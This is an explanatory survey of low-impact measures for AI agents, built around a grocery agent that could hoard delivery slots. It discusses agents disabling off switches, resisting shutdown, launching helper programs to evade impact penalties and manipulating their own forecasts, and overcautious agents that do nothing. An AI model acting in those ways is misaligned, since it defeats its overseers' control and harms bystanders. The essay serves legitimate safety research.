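Plan A beats Plan B when λ is above about $0.00025, because the penalty on the 199 extra slots then exceeds five cents. Above $17.90, the penalty for even one slot exceeds the value of the delivery, and the agent does nothing. The highest workable weight is about 71,000 times the lowest, so the designer could guess very badly and still get Plan A. The designer doesn't need to know how bad a spoiled evening is for a household, but someone does have to think of counting slots.

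Amodei and colleagues also suggest giving an agent a limited budget of impact. Any budget from 1 to 199 slots would lead to Plan A, because the discount requires all 200.

### Setting the weight when impact is harder to count

Counting slots works well because it clearly separates the two plans, but a measure that covers more of the world may not do so. Suppose the designer counts every computer record that changes because of the agent. Any order alters 100,000 records, such as stock levels and driver routes, and each extra reservation alters one more. Plan A then has an impact of 100,000, and Plan B has an impact of 100,199.

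The agent does nothing if λ is above about $0.000179 per record, and chooses Plan B if λ is below that. No value of λ leads to Plan A, because any value low enough to make ordering worthwhile is too low to deter the extra reservations.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) describe this danger in general terms in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. The obvious way to set the weight is to start it so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a designer might lower the weight a million times with no effect and then skip past the safe range on the next step. There may be no safe range, because people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, which could itself be a large impact.

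The designer may also fail to notice that the weight has become too low. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that an agent may know of long-term effects that its designer doesn't foresee. Someone who tested the grocery agent at lower and lower weights would see the groceries arrive under Plan B and might conclude that the weight was right. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight automatically after each observed violation to meet a target rate, but this also requires somebody to observe the harm.

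### Three baselines and their faults

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but it also penalises the agent for changes that other people make. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a sushi restaurant where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the customer eats the dish, the starting state cannot be restored, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, although its own task has nothing to do with sushi. A grocery agent with this baseline might likewise try to stop the neighbours from booking.

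A second baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo the good it has just done. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

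The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the world that would follow if the agent did nothing from the present step on. This baseline includes everything the agent has already done, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. For the same reason, it may fail to repair delayed harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent forecasts this and takes the penalty when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

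Undoing past actions is therefore sometimes bad and sometimes what we want. One proposed solution is to use the second baseline and keep rewarding the agent while the task stays done, for example for every minute that the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with it. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

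Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. This is reasonable for a grocery order, but a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that, under stepwise inaction, an agent driving on a winding road receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the default outcome is always a crash. A designer could replace inaction with a default known to be safe, such as following the road, but would then need a different default for each kind of task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes to Kosoy a related proposal, which compares the agent with one that always delegates to a human.

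### An AI that might never have been switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted even a superintelligent AI with a crude goal to be safe. If told to make paperclips, it should make a few more and otherwise leave the world alone. They give the AI the utility *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is the goal, *R* is the penalty for impact and μ plays the role of λ. They require *u* to have a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while *R* has no limit. Otherwise, the AI might accept an enormous impact in exchange for an even larger number of paperclips.

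Their baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its forecasts of the world if the signal gets through and if it doesn't.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to measure the difference. One is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of values:

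*R* = max |*P*(values | AI on) − *P*(values | AI off)|

The idea is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities, even if none of them matters in itself.

Another approach treats an action as low-impact if nobody could later detect it. For example, if no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. The penalty depends on how much data from the future, say fifty years on, an ideal reasoner would need to work out whether the AI had been turned on. The less data the reasoner needs, the greater the impact, and so the penalty.

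These measures are better suited to the catastrophes Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind than to the grocery case. Plan B would have no predictable effect on the air pressure in Dhaka, and hardly any trace of 199 makeshift dinners would remain after fifty years. The designer could add the number of deliveries in each district to the list of quantities, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

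A low-impact AI may also be useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to get large benefits from it. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a huge change. They divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob, who each supply one of the two coordinates. Each is designed to consider only the case in which the other is off, where the laser would miss anyway and a correct coordinate has little impact. Both supply correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can see that the other is on. It also relies on two small impacts adding up to a large one, which is dangerous when nobody intends it.

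### Pink cars and a cure for cancer

Arbital's account considers what a very capable AI might do to keep its impact low. Suppose impact is the expected distance between the world after a plan and the world if the AI does nothing, and someone tells the AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The cure lowers the death rate, which counts as impact, so the AI could reduce its measured impact by killing enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. It might also alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.

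Exempting the consequences of completing the task from the penalty allows too much. If an AI's task is to paint every car pink, the owners will notice, and nobody wants the AI to prevent that. But if the paint consists of tiny self-replicating machines that go on to consume bystanders, that is also a consequence of painting the cars. It is hard to allow the first consequence and forbid the second without judging which is bad, and penalising change in general was meant to avoid such judgements.

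Arbital also describes a problem that Armstrong noticed, in which two AIs have the same task and each would do it if the other didn't. Each concludes that it has almost no impact, because the outcome would be nearly the same if it did nothing. Suppose the grocery user runs a second agent that would reserve all 200 slots if the first one didn't. If impact is the difference between the world where the first agent acts and the world where it doesn't, that agent can carry out Plan B with no penalty, because the slots would be gone either way.

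Even a measure with such faults could help people decide what to check. Arbital suggests using it to rank a plan's side effects and show the largest ones to the AI's operators. For a grocery order, "Reserve 199 extra slots" should rank near the top. Like any confirmation step, this helps the neighbours only if the user cares about them.

### Counting lost options

Relative reachability measures impact by the options an action removes. For any two states of the world, *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can. In the discounted version, it shrinks with each step the journey takes, so breaking a vase counts as some impact even if the agent could repair it. The impact of being in state *s* instead of the baseline state *s*′ is

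*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

where the sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. In words, it is the average loss of reachability, and gains in reachability don't cancel losses.

Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to improve on a simpler one, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline. The simpler measure gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In the grocery case, neither plan is reversible once the evening is over, so both would get a penalty of 1, and Plan B would still be five cents ahead whatever the penalty's weight.

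To apply relative reachability, suppose a state records only which of the 200 households get a delivery, so that there are 2²⁰⁰ possible states. An agent that has done nothing can still bring about any of them, because it can either leave a slot to a neighbour or waste it. After Plan A, the user has the groceries, so the agent can no longer reach the half of the states in which the user gets no delivery. After Plan B, it can reach only one state. Plan A's impact is therefore 0.5 and Plan B's is almost exactly 1. The agent chooses Plan A when λ is between $0.10 and $35.80.

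The measure ranks the plans correctly, but it hardly distinguishes between degrees of harm in this example. If the agent delivered the user's groceries and spoiled ten neighbours' evenings, its impact would already be 0.9995. The agent would then have almost no reason to spare the other 189 neighbours. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to give some states more weight than others, which could reduce this problem.

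They tested the measure in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Two were the sushi restaurant and the vase on the belt. In the third, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. A score of 1 means the agent did what its designer really wanted, and 0 means it did the harmful thing. The results for discounted relative reachability were:

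| Gridworld | No penalty | Starting state | Agent never acted | Inaction from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 (takes the sushi) | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase on belt | 0.98 | Did well | 0 (puts the vase back) | Did well |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The simpler measure scored 0 in the box world with every baseline. A related measure, based on how well the agent could still pursue other goals, did about as well as relative reachability when both used the third baseline.

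In another test, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the second baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch. Agents penalized for any change in their options, including gains, mostly left it alone, but this penalty also discourages useful changes.

These results are a proof of concept. For each version, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. This shows that a good weight existed, but a designer worried about unforeseen harms would not have that score to choose by. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on the language-model agents now in use has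 mostly dealt with side effects when evaluating agents, not when training them.

### Every act has endless small consequences

One objection is that no action has a small impact if we count everything. Moving a thumb shifts atoms across the galaxy very slightly, and a butterfly's wings may eventually change the weather. If every plan has the maximum impact, every plan gets the same penalty, and Plan B is again five cents ahead. Arbital warns that an AI with a crude model of the world could behave well in training, then learn that all its actions affect everything, after which the penalty would no longer influence its choices.

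Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only predictable effects should count. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an undecided voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but before the vote the breakfast barely changed anyone's estimate of the result, so it counts as low impact.

Arbital raises the concern that this would permit an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. It seems the measure could avoid this by including the number of victims, which an AI can forecast without knowing their names. A harder problem is that the agent makes the forecasts. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could lower its penalty by altering its own model of the world so that it no longer predicts the harm. Making the agent worse at prediction would not solve this,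 because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

### The measure depends on how the world is described

In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a spinning fan is constantly changing if we record the position of its blades, but not if we record only that it is on. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly shift the Earth and so, over a billion years, alter the orbits of the planets. If impact is the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would add almost nothing to the AI's measured impact.

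The same problem affects the grocery case. Suppose the designer measures impact by the number of booking slots filled. If the agent does nothing, the neighbours fill 199 slots. Under Plan A they fill 199 and the agent fills one, and under Plan B the agent fills all 200. Both plans raise the total by one, so no weight on this measure would make the agent prefer Plan A.

Describing the world in many ways at once makes such blind spots less likely. Another option is to learn from people which changes matter. Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more about what is a big change than about what is a good one, since both supporters and opponents of an invasion would call it a major event. They suggest treating an act as high-impact if anyone would consider it so. This helps in the grocery case, because the 199 households would count even if the user didn't care about them. Applied strictly, though,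 the rule could block many acts, since somebody may object to almost anything.

### Good changes count as impact too

A measure that ignores values penalises good changes as well as bad ones. In the calculation with relative reachability, Plan A's entire penalty came from the user getting their groceries. The task reward can offset the penalty for intended effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. An unexpected benefit has no such reward, so if an agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, the penalty would discourage the agent from using it.

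Lindner and colleagues show that ignoring values can also make an agent choose the more harmful option. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The AI chooses the toxic reaction because it produces less waste. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, since a high weight makes the AI shut the plant down and a low weight still favours the toxic reaction.

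Some methods penalise only changes for the worse. Relative reachability counts only lost options, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) counts only decreases in several estimates of how good a situation is. But the designer still has to decide which options or estimates to include.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Krakovna largely accepted the objection, saying that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. One illustration was an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether this matters depends on whether the water was special to somebody. Krakovna replied that a designer can build human preferences into the measure through how it describes the world or weights different options.

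Critics can then ask why we should measure impact instead of teaching the agent human values directly. Krakovna was unsure, but thought a separate term for low impact might make the agent's reward easier for people to understand. Naiff and Goel add that the measure can be inaccurate for very large changes, as long as it steers the agent away from them, and that overestimating an impact usually only makes the agent somewhat less useful. These are good reasons to expect a rough measure to be enough for the grocery case, where it only has to make 199 lost deliveries count for more than five cents, but they are less persuasive for the chemical plant, where the agent must know which waste is poisonous.

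## Impact measures based on what can still be achieved

Some researchers measure an agent's impact by how much it changes somebody's ability to reach goals, because the size of a physical change is a poor guide to how much it affects people. A spinning fan constantly changes the state of a room without making anything harder for anyone, while losing a key changes almost nothing physically but can spoil somebody's day. On this view, a broken vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it any more. Relative reachability partly captures this idea by counting the states an agent can no longer reach. Later methods look at goals instead, which raises the question of whose goals to count.

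### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the best-known method of this kind, attainable utility preservation (AUP). They imagine a designer who gives an agent the wrong reward and corrects it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the factory's equipment, so the agent should stay able to pursue the corrected goal. That goal isn't known in advance, but broken equipment gets in the way of many goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue a varied set of them will probably be able to pursue the corrected one.

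The designer first gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but uses to measure its impact. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) is the same quantity if it first does nothing for one step. The penalty adds up the differences:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

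This number depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scale, such as the sum of all the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), which is what the agent could achieve across the whole set after doing nothing. With *R* as the reward for the task, the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

An action that halves the agent's ability to achieve every auxiliary goal then has a penalty of λ/2.

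Gains in ability count as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would again allow an agent to disable its off switch.

A comparison over a single step can still miss most of the effect. Suppose the operators will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, at one point per step. Disabling the switch now instead of one step later changes its attainable total by only one point. Disabling the switch instead of being shut down changes the total by 250 points at the discount rate Turner and colleagues used. Their full version therefore forecasts several steps of inaction after each choice and compares the results.

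That version achieved the best outcome in all five of their gridworlds, which tested whether an agent would jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. Their version of relative reachability failed with the switch and the vase. They blamed its baseline and its focus on losses, and expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's choices for both. The auxiliary goals were random numbers attached to states, and five of them were enough in the crate world. But when the weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and the agent could then no longer achieve any of the auxiliary goals.

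### Plans A and B with different auxiliary goals

We can apply AUP to the grocery case by treating each plan as a single action and comparing the results an hour later. Suppose 180 neighbours try to book during that hour. If the agent does nothing, 20 slots remain for the user and the other 19 neighbours. Plan A has no penalty under any of the following goals, but Plan B's penalty depends on the goal.

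| Auxiliary goal | Attainable after doing nothing | After Plan A | After Plan B | Plan B's penalty, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent places an order tomorrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent controls as many of tonight's slots as possible | 20 | 20 | 200 | 9 |
| As many neighbours as possible get a delivery tonight by booking one | 199 | 199 | 0 | 1 |

With the first goal, Plan B leaves the agent's abilities intact and stays five cents ahead of Plan A for any value of λ. With the second, Plan A scores higher once λ is above about $0.0056. Plan B is penalised there because the agent gains control. This penalty indirectly reflects the neighbours' loss, since the agent gains only the slots they would have taken. A version that penalised only the agent's losses would give Plan B no penalty.

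The third goal measures what the neighbours can do for themselves, and Plan A scores better once λ is above five cents. But AUP measures only what the agent can do. A designer could give the agent an auxiliary goal such as getting a delivery to household 57, and Plan B would then count as reducing the agent's ability. Relative reachability ranked the plans correctly for a similar reason, since each state in that calculation recorded every household's delivery. In both cases, the designer has to think of the neighbours' deliveries in advance.

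### SafeLife and the single random goal

The early gridworlds had a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and noted that AUP and similar measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells correspond to the vase, since the reward ignores them. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent.

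The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. Turner and colleagues used the recorded images to train a neural network that compressed each view of the grid into a single number. Raising that number became the only auxiliary goal, although nobody had designed it to represent anything in particular. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how high the agent could push the number from any position. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty whenever an action changed how high it could push the number. Some tasks used longer schedules.

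| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a still world | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, prevented more side effects in two of the three still worlds, but the agent with this penalty earned less reward. In the world with random new cells, it wandered and usually earned no reward.

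It is surprising that one arbitrary goal worked at all. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so almost any goal will reveal the damage. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since they could not explain why using four or eight goals worked worse than using one. The results also depend on how the random goal is generated. When they replaced the compressed number with a random weighting of the image, side effects fell by 48% in the world with random new cells and only slightly elsewhere.

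The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on, although the penalty still reduced side effects in a separate experiment with a new level for every episode. SafeLife has no bystanders, and its green cells are fragile but don't want anything, so the results are better evidence about damage to objects, such as vases, than about effects on people, such as neighbours.

These experiments are more than six years old and used small networks trained from scratch. Later work has added other agents. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, for instance, combines a side-effect penalty with a model of what others think and want.

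### Keeping future tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. While the agent works on its current task, it earns an extra reward for remaining able to complete a possible next task. The paper treats every state of the world as equally likely to be the next goal. If the agent could reach that goal in *n* steps, the extra reward is γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. This reward is close to 1 for a nearby goal and zero for one the agent can't reach.

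This again gives the agent a reason to take the customer's plate of sushi, since no later task can involve sushi that the customer has eaten. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. They imagine a second, reference agent that has followed the default from the start. Both agents then head for the future goal, and the reward depends on whichever takes longer:

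extra reward = γ^max(*n*, *n*′)

where *n*′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. The reference agent let the customer eat, so it can never reach a goal that involves the sushi, and *n*′ is infinite. The extra reward is therefore zero whether or not the agent takes the plate. A vase that the agent breaks is still intact for the reference agent, so the agent does lose reward for breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, where chance plays no part, this reward gives the agent no reason to depart from the default except to do its task.

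They compared it with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The figures are averages per episode.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Jams a box | Jams boxes while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

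The second method again fails with the boxes, because one unavoidable irreversible step already costs the agent its whole reward for reversibility.

The exact calculation ran out of memory on a level with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimated the extra reward worked on that level, but an agent using it still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with three for an agent without the reward. In environments without randomness, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability, so it protects the neighbours only if the states record their deliveries. The method considers only future tasks that the agent itself would do.

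### What other people can still achieve

*Be Considerate* changes whose future counts. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues reward an agent partly for how well others could expect to do in the world it leaves behind. Leaving out the discount, its total reward is

α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)

where *s*′ is the final state, each *V* is a possible account of how well somebody could do from there, and *P*(*V*) is its probability. The α's are the caring coefficients. The agent doesn't need to know who the others are or how many there will be.

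In one experiment, two agents had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. The first agent could return the key on its way out or leave with it.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key, and the second avoids losing 90, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough for the first agent to return it. The same calculation gave a threshold of 1/39,800 in the grocery example. With a weight above 1, the first agent waits for the second to finish with the key, which shifts the delay from the second agent to the first without improving the total.

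The method suits the grocery case because it measures the loss to each household. When every slot is taken, a household can't get a delivery whatever it does, so its attainable value drops by $10. The designer has to know that households want deliveries, but doesn't have to foresee that an agent might reserve all 200 slots to trigger a discount. The method also works if the user doesn't care about the neighbours, as long as the developer, not the user, sets the coefficients.

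Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to find out realistically what everyone in a district wants, and how to compare one person's gains with another's. Too much concern for one person can also hurt someone else. In another of their examples, an agent with a high coefficient for a neighbour gives up 50 points to build a fence around the neighbour's garden, and a third agent has to walk further as a result. Their main version also counts the effects on others only when the agent finishes, so an agent that has done harm may have a reason never to finish.

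### Second agents and unregistered power

A penalty on changes in what an agent can achieve may fail if the agent can start a second agent. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to control as many slots as possible, and the agent could control 20 after doing nothing. It writes a helper program that will reserve all 200 slots, but will hand over exactly 20 if the first agent ever starts collecting them. The first agent can still get exactly 20 slots, so it can launch the helper without a penalty. It then does nothing, again without a penalty, while the helper carries out Plan B.

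This works only if the first agent gives up some control, because if the helper obeyed every order, its 200 slots would count among the first agent's own abilities. A penalty for gaining an ability encourages this trick, whereas one that requires the agent to keep an ability can be harder to evade because the agent must actually keep it. Counting the helper's abilities as the agent's own would prevent this, but it would require a definition of a helper, and a scheduled script that performs one fixed action has no goals or choices to measure.

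The trick doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since many of today's agents can routinely start other agents. A penalty based on changes in what the neighbours can do would be more robust, because they can't book a taken slot, whether the agent or its helper holds it. The agent would still have to predict what the helper will do.

A penalty can also miss a gain in power that doesn't change how well the agent can achieve the chosen auxiliary goals. If the auxiliary goal is to place an order tomorrow, its attainable value is already 1 and can't rise, however many accounts or slots the agent acquires. A very capable agent could also hold its measured ability steady by building a device that restrains the agent whenever it pursues the auxiliary goal and leaves it free otherwise.

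One proposed fix uses the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal and penalises the agent for becoming better able to achieve it. This is meant to discourage agents from accumulating power, but it doesn't protect the neighbours. If the grocery agent waits a moment, it can still carry out Plan B afterwards. Carrying out Plan B now therefore doesn't make the agent better able to achieve its task, so the penalty is zero.

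### Low impact as one of five ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives, in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The impact measure is a form of AUP for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. It compares what the agent believes will happen if it acts with what it believes will happen if it does nothing.

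The agent adds up the five scores, but the weights are far enough apart that the safety objectives outrank the task. If the value of the task lies between −*B* and *B*, and *c* is the smallest nonzero impact, the weight on low impact must be more than 2*B*/*c* times the weight on the task. In the grocery case, suppose the task is never worth more than $20 either way, and impact is the share of the 199 neighbours who can no longer book. The smallest impact is then 1/199, so the weight on low impact must be more than 7,960 times the weight on the task. With these weights, neither five cents nor $17 could justify Plan B.

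Under a strict ranking, the agent won't place an ordinary order on a busy evening if it would leave one neighbour without a slot, because the penalty would be more than $40. Nayebi suggests a variant that ignores impacts below a threshold, mainly to make the weights easier to set. This variant would also let the agent place ordinary orders.

Nayebi proves that an agent with exactly these objectives meets the safety conditions in a one-step model where a human can switch it off. If the agent learns the objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation is bounded and grows with the size of the errors. The design also addresses the problem of second agents by requiring that every agent the first one launches inherit the same objectives. But if somebody tampers with an agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave, though it can be checked over a limited number of steps.

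The work is purely theoretical, and Nayebi says it is not a "turn-key solution for current LLMs". The proofs work with almost any varied set of auxiliary goals, but to protect the neighbours, the set must include goals that their loss would affect.

### Attempts with language-model agents

Researchers have done little to apply these measures to language-model agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. A shopping agent sees a few web pages and has no list of the states the district could be in, so it has no table of what anyone could achieve from each state.

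"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. If the grocery agent pauses during checkout, its reservation may expire, but if it pauses while holding 200 reservations, it prevents everyone else from booking.

Overman and Bayati avoid both obstacles by using language models' ratings of actions instead of attainable values. In their test on text adventure games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each action on matters such as honesty and fairness. The penalty was the total difference between their ratings of an action and of a safe alternative. The games offer no way to do nothing, so the safe alternative was the action with the fewest ethical violations.

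In one game, the unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 10%, the agent's violation rate was 10.9% and its average reward was 49.0. An agent that always took the safest action had no avoidable violations but earned only 35.0. The penalty therefore preserved most of the reward, but it no longer measures what anyone can still achieve. It would protect the neighbours only if one of the raters recognised that reserving every slot was unfair.

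*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalises a side effect more directly. It studies language-model agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow, some of which harm a team that isn't present. When agents were penalised for such harm, the share of risky favours that hurt the absent team fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help dropped by the same amount. This is evidence that a penalty can influence language models, but the researchers already knew which harm to penalise, so it doesn't show that a general measure would find harms nobody had listed. They also tried automatic reports of downstream errors caused by an agent's earlier changes, which seemed to help agents keep granting favours but carry them out more safely.

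Developers mostly rely on simpler substitutes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, which lets a provider label a tool as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. Other software blocks actions that are hard to reverse, or gives each action only the permissions it needs. These guards don't require a list of states or a forecast of what everyone could achieve, and they might well have prevented a database deletion. They are less suited to Plan B. The agent can release any of its 200 reservations with one more click, so a guard that checks reservations one at a time would probably allow them all.

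## Alternatives to maximising: good-enough plans, doubt about the goal, and deference

An impact penalty changes how an agent scores plans, but the agent still looks for the plan with the highest score. Other remedies change how the agent chooses. It can settle for a plan that is good enough, treat its stated goal as uncertain, or leave the decision to its principal.

### Any plan over the bar

*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the standard version of satisficing, in which an agent tries options until it finds one above its "aspiration level" and then sticks with it. This saves effort because the agent doesn't have to compare every option. Suppose the grocery user accepts any bill up to $43, which corresponds to a score of 17. An agent that starts with ordinary orders finds Plan A, stops, and never discovers the discount.

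But Plan B is also good enough, so an agent that happens to look at discounts first will stop there. Holding slots is free, so the agent could also place its order while holding anywhere from 0 to 199 spare ones. All 200 versions are good enough for the user, and 199 of them leave somebody without a delivery. An agent that picked one at random would cost the neighbours $995 on average.

A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the job, since a maximiser's plan will almost certainly be good enough. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes this as an obvious objection to satisficing.

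In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent aims for an expected result within an acceptable range, then uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the plans that achieve it. If the range is a bill of $42 to $43 and the safety criterion is to hold as few slots as possible, the agent chooses Plan A. The designer still has to think of counting slots, as with an impact measure, but doesn't have to decide how many cents a slot is worth.

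### Random choice among the best ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful version of satisficing, called quantilizing, in a 2016 conference paper. A quantilizer starts from ordinary plans, such as the ones human shoppers would choose, weighted by how often people choose them. It ranks these plans by its objective and picks at random from the best fraction *q*, so with *q* = 0.01 it picks from the top 1%.

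The method limits expected harm even when the objective ignores that harm. Let *D*(*a*) be the share of shoppers who would choose plan *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the chance that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction *q* and scales up the rest so that the chances add up to 1, which means dividing by *q*. No plan can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among shoppers:

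*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* causes, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*) × *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *h*(*a*)

The last sum is the expected harm from an ordinary shopper, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as large. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which plans cause it.

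Suppose one shopper in a million would choose Plan B, and no other ordinary plan harms anyone. The expected harm from an ordinary shopper is then $1,990 divided by a million, or about a fifth of a cent. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that, or about 20 cents. To see what the user gives up, suppose ordinary shoppers' bills for this basket are spread evenly between $42.10 and $52.10.

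| How the agent chooses | Average bill | Chance of Plan B | Expected loss to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a random shopper (*q* = 1) | $47.10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.002 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | $42.60 | 1 in 100,000 | $0.02 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | $42.15 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.20 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.001 | $42.105 | 1 in 1,000 | $1.99 |
| Maximiser | $42.05 | Certain | $1,990 |

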